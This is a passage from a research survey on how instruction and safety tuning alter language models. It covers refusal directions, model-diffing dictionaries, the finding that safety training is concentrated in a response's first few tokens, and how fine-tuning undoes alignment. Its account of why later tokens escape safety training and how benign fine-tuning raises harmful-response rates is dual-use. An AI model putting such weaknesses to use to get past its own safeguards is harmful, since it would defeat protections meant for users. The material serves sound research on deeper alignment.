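| Safe responses to harmful requests after removing the direction | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after adding the direction | about 50% | under 5% |

Without intervention, the tuned model responded safely to all the harmful requests. Removing the direction built from the tuned model's list was as effective as removing the true refusal direction. The cosine of 0.51 is also far above the 0.17 or so that the best combination of 64 random directions would typically reach in a space of this size.

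Old directions are therefore enough to control refusal, but a cosine of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length, and the rest could be new. Even if tuning had created a completely new refusal direction, harmful requests would still activate any old entries that happened to point partly the same way. The selection method would pick out those entries, and they would appear to have drifted. Evidence that the 64 entries respond to related text in the base model, such as text about danger or apologies, would make the case for reuse much stronger.

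Reasoning training offers another example of reuse. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied how a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled into Llama 3.1 8B backtracks, or abandons one line of thought for another, often with the word "Wait". They ran the base model on the reasoning model's text and computed a direction from the base model's internal states shortly before the backtracking. Adding this direction to the reasoning model's states increased backtracking about as much as adding a direction computed from the reasoning model itself. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, and neither made the base model backtrack. The researchers present this as an existence proof in one model, since the direction is also active in many places where no backtracking follows.

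Reuse may explain less in distilled models, which learn from another model's worked solutions. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), steering base models closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores between them and versions trained with reinforcement learning. When the comparison was with distilled versions, steering closed almost none of the gap for the smallest models and 15% to 20% for the largest.

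### Whether the two accounts conflict

The seemingly contradictory crosscoder and feature-drift results are largely compatible, because a "chat-only" entry can represent an old concept in a new context. Suppose the base model has a concept of danger that is active in news reports about explosions. After tuning, the same concept also becomes active at the end of a user's request for bomb-making instructions. A researcher using a base SAE would see its danger entry active in a new context and report drift. But the base model's state at the end of the request does not contain the concept, so a crosscoder can learn an entry that is active only there, with a base vector of zero. The researcher would then report that entry as chat-only.

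Minder and colleagues call that outcome ideal for a crosscoder, with a shared entry for contexts where both models use the concept and exclusive entries for the rest. Latent scaling would not correct the label, because it checks the base model's states only where the entry is active. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish new concepts from old ones that have shifted to new contexts.

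One result suggests that the surviving entries are not just copies of old directions. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, no chat-only vector had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any entry whose Δ was below 0.6. Some such pairs would be likely if tuning had only activated existing directions in new contexts. However, the check leaves out entries with Δ between 0.6 and 0.9, which are present in both models but stronger in the tuned one. A chat-only vector could also be a mixture of several old ones.

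Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, compared several dictionaries on the same Gemma pair. They point out that an SAE trained on the tuned model, with latent scaling applied afterwards, will tend to miss concepts that tuning reuses in new contexts, whereas a crosscoder gives those concepts chat-only entries. They also trained an SAE on the difference between the two models' states. It closed 88% of the gap in predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. But the difference alone doesn't show whether a concept was already present before tuning, since a rise in strength from 0 to 2 and a rise from 1 to 3 both give a difference of 2.

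| Dictionary | How an old concept in a new context appears |
|---|---|
| SAE trained on the base model | An old entry with new activations |
| SAE trained on the tuned model, with latent scaling | Often a shared entry |
| Crosscoder | Often a chat-only entry |
| SAE trained on the difference | An entry for the change, whether the concept is old or new |

A base SAE has the opposite limitation. It has no entry for a concept the base model lacks, so it can only approximate that concept with old ones. It also does not always work for discovery. Dumas and colleagues could not interpret the base-SAE entries they found to be most specific to tuned Gemma. Galichin and colleagues had more success in the same model by looking for a single known behaviour.

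In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserve some entries in a crosscoder's dictionary for each model, and these entries cannot help reconstruct the other model's states. On artificial data with known concepts, this design recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually also labelled more shared or meaningless entries as exclusive. The number of "new" concepts found therefore depends partly on how many entries the researcher reserves.

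A better test would look for a chat-only vector in the base model across a wide range of other texts. If the vector is active there with a related meaning, tuning has reused it. If it is never active and the base model does not respond coherently when steered with it, the case for a new concept is much stronger.

### Why narrow fine-tuning is a poor substitute

Researchers often test these methods on models fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, because they then know what the method should find. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) used ten such models. Its design, which reserves space for differences, found an entry behind the new behaviour in all ten. Two other designs missed some of these changes, even though the changes were known to exist. An earlier design with designated shared entries succeeded in six models, and a standard BatchTopK crosscoder in four or five, depending on how many entries it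 kept active.

Narrow fine-tuning may change a model in ways that are unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on material such as false facts about baking, risky financial advice or a word-guessing game. For each model, they compared the internal states before and after fine-tuning on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts, and averaged the differences. Decoding this average into words often revealed the training topic. For the baking model, one of the top words was "Culinary". Adding the average to a model's states made it write text like its training data.

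An AI agent tried to work out from these results what each model had learned. It identified the general purpose of 91% of the models with up to five questions to them. An agent without the results identified 39%, even with 50 questions.

The researchers attribute the traces to overfitting. When every training example shares a topic, a model can reduce its loss by representing that topic all the time. Removing the trace worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested and improved predictions on ordinary text in two of them. Adding a tenth as much unrelated text to the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably, but one model then learned the intended facts less well.

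Broad chat tuning left few or no such traces, presumably because its examples cover so many topics. A narrow fine-tune was still easy to detect when the researchers compared it with the original base model, even though that comparison also included all the changes from chat tuning. A dictionary that finds every narrow change may therefore do much worse on instruction tuning, where the changes are more varied and none appears in every text.

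## How far into a response the change reaches, and how much information it takes

Instruction tuning changes some words of a response far more than others. Researchers noticed this before most comparisons of the models' internal processing had been done, by counting the examples tuning needs and the words it changes.

### A thousand examples

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tuned a model called LIMA on only 1,000 examples. They took 750 from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote most of the others themselves in the style of a helpful assistant. The examples totaled about 750,000 tokens.

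Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Bard's in 58%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model tuned from the same base on 52,000 examples. LIMA learned some behaviours from very few examples. Adding 30 sample dialogues greatly improved its conversations. With only 13 examples of harmful or dubious requests, it responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but only six of the ten with malicious intent.

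The experiment shows that a small, well-chosen set of examples can teach a strong base model to respond in the style of an assistant. It is weaker evidence about the model's ability, because people may prefer an answer for its style even when its reasoning is wrong.

### Which words change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing base and tuned models token by token. The tuned model writes a response, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, the base model receives the prompt and the response so far, and ranks every possible next token. The base rank is where the tuned model's token falls in that ranking. A position is unshifted if this rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is 4 or more.

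Suppose the tuned model answers the France question with "The capital of France is Paris." Given only the question, the base model might rank "The" sixth, behind words that would start another question, so the first position is shifted. Given "The capital of France is", both models rank "Paris" first, so the position of "Paris" is unshifted.

Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of the positions in Llama 2 7B Chat's responses were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. Vicuna and a tuned Mistral 7B also had few shifted positions. The tokens that shifted most often were words such as "However", "Here", "Thank" and "cannot", which set a tone, organise an answer or begin a refusal. Words that carried facts were mostly unshifted. The tuned and base models also differed less as the response went on. From soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's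 top five, and by the end the base model gave it a probability close to 1.

Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without tuning. They gave base models a fixed prompt with general instructions and three sample answers in an assistant's style. With this prompt, the strongest base models they tested, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B, scored as well as or better than their tuned versions.

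The token comparison understates how much the two models differ when each writes alone, because the base model is always continuing the tuned model's text, which already has the tone and structure of an answer. Even with that text, the base model would choose a different token at 22.3% of positions, or about 45 times in a 200-token response. On its own, its response would often diverge at the first of these positions and stay different.

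Counting positions also gives every token equal weight, although a single token such as "cannot" may determine the whole response. In Zhou's experiment on mathematics problems, forcing a tuned Llama to use the base model's token at one position lowered its accuracy by about three percentage points.

### Safety training and the start of a response

Whether a model refuses a harmful request can depend on the first few tokens of its response. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B Chat 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of its responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then made base models start their responses with such phrases and let them continue freely. The table gives the share of responses that were harmful.

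| Base model | No fixed opening | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.6% | 14.4% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 85.4% | 14.1% | 3.9% | 1.0% |

A base model can therefore complete a refusal that it would rarely begin. Safety training can make the model likely to begin a refusal and leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged. In an extreme case, training could lower the probability of an unsafe answer's first token to zero while leaving every later token certain given the first. The whole answer would then have zero probability, and the model would look perfectly safe in ordinary tests.

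To find out how far real safety training reaches, Qi and colleagues used harmful answers that another model had written. They fed each answer y to the base and tuned models along with its request x, and measured

KL(p_tuned(· | x, y₁…y_{k−1}) ‖ p_base(· | x, y₁…y_{k−1}))

at each position k. In both the Llama and Gemma pairs, the divergence was much higher in the first few positions than later. Once a response has got past the point where a refusal would normally begin, the safety training therefore offers much less protection.

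Some of this decline is probably not specific to safety. Lin and colleagues found that the divergence also shrinks with position on a broad mix of prompts, and any text tends to become easier to predict as its context grows. But a low divergence is more worrying when the text is harmful, because a model that had learned to recover would tend to break off, and its predictions would differ sharply from the base model's wherever it did so.

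### Why later positions learn less

Qi and colleagues' explanation is that the training data rarely include responses that begin with harmful content and then refuse. People who write example responses don't write them that way. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own responses, and once it reliably begins with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening to recover from.

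Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give another reason why training changes later tokens less, which applies even to those in the training data. SFT on a refusal minimises the sum of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gives to each correct token. The gradient of one term with respect to the correct token's logit is p − 1. If the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.02 as the first word after a harmful request, the gradient is −0.98, so training strongly raises that probability. If it then gives "fulfill" a probability of 0.99 after "I cannot", the gradient is −0.01, so that token contributes very little to the update.

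They call the base model's tendency to continue as a response has begun autoregressive consistency. Their theorem turns it into a limit on how much SFT or DPO can change late positions, under these assumptions:

- For every training response and every ε > 0, there is a position t_c after which the base model gives each next token a probability above 1 − ε. This applies to harmful responses as well as refusals.
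- Throughout training, constants limit how fast the logits change with the weights (C), the second derivative of the late next-token probabilities (B) and the size of the loss gradient (G).
- Training is plain gradient descent for a fixed number of steps, K, with a small enough step size η:

η ≤ (√(ε + ε₂) − √ε) / (αKG), where α = max(C/√2, √(B/2)).

The theorem's conclusion is that the next-token distribution at every position after t_c stays within ε₂ of the base model's. Lyu and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the early tokens are learned well.

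The theorem relies heavily on the step-size condition. Each step has length at most ηG, so K steps can move the weights at most KηG, and the condition caps this product. The theorem therefore covers only training that stays close to the base model, and real training may go further.

The first assumption is also much stronger than the evidence for it. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that base Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B assigned to each token in 256 refusals and 256 harmful responses. The probabilities rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5. They describe this as support for a weaker version of the assumption, reasonably noting that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where several wordings may be equally good. But at 0.5 the gradient on the correct logit is still −0.5, about half as strong as in the first-word example above. A response has many more late tokens than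 early ones, so their combined signal need not be small. It may still have little effect if it mostly favors one equivalent wording over another and partly cancels out across examples, while every example pushes the first token towards refusal.

Young (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* without requiring the exact words to be predictable. He proves that when training depends on whether the response as a whole is harmful, the gradient concentrates on the positions where this is decided and vanishes beyond them. Suppose a response has a 50% chance of turning out harmful before its first word, and a 1% chance after "I cannot". Later words can then hardly change the expected score, even if many wordings remain possible.

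The preference data may add to the effect. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues) reports that the signal separating preferred from rejected responses is often concentrated in the early tokens. A model trained on such pairs would have less to learn from later tokens, even if its gradients were equally strong at every token.

### Training that reaches further

If the training data and objective cause this pattern, changing them should alter it. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat further on 256 harmful requests. In half of the cases, the response began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched abruptly to a refusal. After this training, the model diverged from the base model much more than before at later positions in harmful answers. Its general usefulness declined slightly, with its win rate against a reference model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

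Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, got a larger effect at later positions by changing the order of training rather than the examples. Standard DPO takes its preference pairs in random order and penalises the model for moving away from a fixed reference model. Their method sorts the pairs from easy to hard, where a pair is easy if the untrained model's response is closer to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. It then trains in three stages, introducing harder pairs gradually within each and using the model from one stage as the reference for the next.

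They measured the suppression of each token of an unsafe response,

δ(t) = log p_before(y_t | x, y₁…y_{t−1}) − log p_after(y_t | x, y₁…y_{t−1}),

which is positive when training has made the token less likely. Averaged over Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B, mean suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after staged training. With natural logarithms, a suppression of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 makes it about 8,000 times less likely. On three sets of harmful requests unlike the training data, harmful responses fell from 23.5% after standard DPO to 9.9% after staged training, and scores on two general benchmarks changed by about three points at most.

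Safety training can change a response well past its opening. Even standard DPO had a considerable effect at positions 20 to 100, which doesn't fit a strict reading of the gradient argument. However, Kumar and colleagues started from unusual versions of the models, whose original safety training had been removed.

The staged method also seems to strengthen the effect at all positions more than it extends the effect deeper into the response. Total suppression rose about threefold and suppression at positions 20 to 100 rose by a factor of 2.7, so the later positions did not gain relative to the rest. Updating the reference model probably explains part of the increase, since each stage lets the model move further from where it began. Making an unsafe token less likely also does not necessarily make a refusal more likely, because the lost probability could go to other unsafe words.

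Where the change occurs can also depend on where the model makes its decision. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the conversation, then a token that records its decision, and then a response. The divergence between models with and without this training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. This is what we would expect from Young's argument, since whether the response is harmful now depends on a later token.

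### What the model still represents late in a response

A tuned model's internal state may indicate that its response is harmful even when this doesn't change what the model writes. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Any-Depth Alignment* by interrupting harmful and harmless responses every 25 tokens, up to 500 tokens in. At each interruption, they inserted the chat-template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn and trained a linear classifier on the model's internal state at those tokens. The classifier distinguished harmful from harmless responses with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families. A classifier that used the state at the last response token before the interruption did consistently worse.

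In tests on four other sets of harmful requests, the first kind of classifier still detected nearly all harmful responses up to 2,500 tokens in. The inserted tokens also led most of the well-aligned models to start refusing in more than 95% of cases.

The information needed for a refusal is therefore still available long after the opening, but the model makes little use of it in ordinary generation. This signal shows only that a capacity is present, as does the refusal direction, which a tuned model can respond to even on harmless requests. The classifier results don't establish how much of the signal comes from tuning, since a base model that had read hundreds of tokens of harmful text might also represent it as harmful. The refusals are better evidence of tuning, because base models have had little or no training on the template tokens that triggered them.

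### The shortest program that reaches a score

Even a change that affects every token of a response might take very little information to specify. Vergara-Browne and colleagues call their measure of this, the length of the shortest sufficient program, task complexity. A task consists of a distribution of inputs, such as grade-school mathematics problems, and a rule for scoring answers. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, the conditional task complexity is

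C(T_δ | θ) = the smallest length(P) for which score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ,

where P is a program. Its length counts only what someone has to add to the weights. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many tasks which would otherwise require very long programs need only short ones once a pretrained model is available.

No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues build programs in three ways and record the shortest one that reaches each score. Its length is an upper limit on the minimum, because a shorter program may exist.

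| What the program stores | What it does when it runs | Where it tends to be best |
|---|---|---|
| A compressed prompt | Adds the prompt to each question | Shortest programs |
| Compressed training examples | Fine-tunes the model on them, then answers | Medium lengths |
| The weights of a small adapter | Adds the adapter to the model, then answers | Longest programs |

Compressing text with the model itself takes about −log₂ p bits for each token, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A token with a probability of one half therefore takes one bit. A large model might need two or three bits per token for text like LIMA's training set. At that rate, all 1,000 examples would fit in roughly 200 to 300 kilobytes.

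Some of the programs are very short. On GSM8K, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on their own. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, brought OLMo 3 32B to 72.2%. A program of 3,992 bits raised OLMo 3 7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Following precise instructions took longer programs, and the best scores required a little over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

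Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared checkpoints from before and after pretraining and post-training. No program they found for a randomly initialised OLMo 3 7B scored above 1.1% on GSM8K, while the best score with the pretrained model was 67.6%. Pretraining therefore made strong performance reachable, but reaching the best score could take a long program. For pretrained models, the best programs ranged from about 0.6 megabytes for OLMo 3 7B to 6.2 gigabytes for SmolLM3 3B, both on GSM8K. After post-training, they report that strong performance takes a program of under a kilobyte. In their more detailed results, making programs longer than about 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, hardly helps.

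The contrast is real, but it is easy to exaggerate because post-training had already stored information about these tasks in the weights, and the definition does not count anything in the weights. For both models, the post-training data included the training sets for the two main tasks, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the drop. The figure of under a kilobyte therefore covers only what someone must add to a finished model and leaves out the information that post-training put into it.

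The 6.2-gigabyte figure may be far too high. It is about the size of SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each, so the program probably contains an entire fine-tuned copy of the model. The largest training set in the study takes only about 30 million bits, or less than 4 megabytes, and a program that stored it and repeated the training might do nearly as well.

Fine-tuning a model with three billion weights may change nearly all of them, and storing even one bit per weight would take three billion bits. But anyone with the base model, the training data and the exact procedure can reproduce the run, so the update contains no more information than the data and a short script, which together take about a hundredth as many bits.

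### Short descriptions with large effects

A short addition can have a large effect. The 545-byte program more than doubled the score of a 32-billion-parameter model, and an instruction to answer every question in French would need only a few bytes but would change nearly every word of the answers.

The distinction matters most for safety. Whether a model refuses or complies can be recorded in a single bit, yet it is the most important fact about the response. A change in behaviour can therefore be large even if it takes little information to describe, just as the rank of a weight update is a poor guide to whether the update matters.

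The length of a program also does not show where in the model the change takes place. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain through simple changes to the final selection of tokens. As Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe the results, retraining only the output layer was not enough for good performance on reasoning tasks, which the paper took as evidence that alignment is more than superficial. But when Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied this method to OLMo 3 7B, the resulting programs were longer and less accurate than the best alternatives, even though the method changed only the output layer.

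### Gains that continue with more data

The main objection to the superficial alignment hypothesis is that performance often keeps improving long after the first thousand examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 or so examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require several facts. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law,

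P ∝ D^(1/b).

If b were 5, doubling the data would multiply accuracy by 2^(1/5), or about 1.15. The formula can hold only over a limited range, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but it describes steady gains with no early plateau.

To separate style from ability, they sorted the errors Llama 3 8B made after different amounts of training. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic errors continued to fall as the training set grew.

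They also trained Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and compared it with versions trained on 1,000 examples of a specific task. On GSM8K, the LIMA version scored 14.7% and the mathematics version 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers using LIMA's own instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version 0.24%. A model can therefore win most comparisons while getting most of its answers wrong, so the preference tests in the original evidence cannot show that 1,000 examples are enough to bring out a model's abilities.

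Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that a model's capabilities do not all come from pretraining, because the model can greatly improve its reasoning, or learn to apply it, during post-training. Improving reasoning is very different from learning to apply it, but accuracy curves cannot distinguish the two. A base model that could already solve the problems, but only unreliably, would also improve steadily with training.

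Defining task complexity relative to a target score avoids part of the dispute. OLMo 3 32B made a large first gain on GSM8K, reaching 72.2%, with only 545 bytes. Reaching 78.4% took about 151 kilobytes, nearly 300 times as much information, and much longer programs did not improve the score substantially. Both sides can accept these results, which support the hypothesis if "superficial" means that good performance takes little information, but count against it if the word means that a small training set is enough to bring out the model's full ability.

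### Drifting back towards pretraining

A change that is easy to make may also be easy to undo. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that tuned models are elastic, in the sense that further training tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They describe a model as a program that compresses all its training data at once. If a small amount of new data arrives, the model has to compress the older data slightly less well, and their theorem holds that the loss for each older dataset is inversely proportional to its size:

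change in fit to dataset i ∝ 1 / (size of dataset i).

If the pretraining data were 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would worsen 10,000 times faster. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

The theorem assumes that the probabilities of different texts in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, with a few common texts and a long tail of rare ones. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as their main theoretical limitation. The theorem also treats the model as if it had trained on all the data together, so that only the amount of each kind matters. Real models are trained on the alignment data last, and recent training usually has more influence than the amount of data would suggest.

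Their experiments test two predictions. The first, resistance, is that training a model away from its pretrained state is harder than training it back. They saved three successive checkpoints during SFT, then trained earlier checkpoints on responses from later ones, and vice versa. Training later checkpoints on earlier responses gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by very little, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. But the two directions use different target texts. If earlier checkpoints simply write more predictable responses, training on them will give a lower loss whether or not the model tends to return to its pretrained state.

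The second prediction, rebound, is that more thoroughly tuned models revert faster. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B to write positive film reviews, using between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and then trained them on up to 2,000 negative ones. The models trained on the largest number of positive examples started out the most positive, but their positivity dropped fastest and they ended up more negative than the others. The initial drop was also faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

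The tuning of these models is easy to reverse, but a pull towards pretraining is only one possible explanation. The new examples were the opposite of the old ones, so they pushed the models in the same direction as the proposed pull. A pull alone should make the models converge on the base model's behaviour, and would not explain why the most positive models ended up lowest. Training on unrelated text would be a cleaner test, because the content of that text should not itself push the models to reverse the tuning.

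*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) traces the drift to training examples with large gradients, which are the ones that differ most from what the tuned model would have written. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, observe that existing explanations of why alignment is fragile rely on either the geometry of the gradients or a shift in the model's outputs.

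Qi and colleagues found that much of the safety lost in further training is lost in the first few tokens of a response, where the original safety training also took effect. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on harmless summaries of dialogues, and its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. They then repeated the training with a penalty that kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens of each response close to their original values and constrained later tokens much less. The rate rose only to 3.2%, and the model learned to summarise nearly as well, scoring 50.1 instead of 51.7 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries. How easily further training undoes safety training also depends on the model. The same data, without the penalty, raised the rate for a tuned Gemma 7B only from 1.8% to 2.0%.
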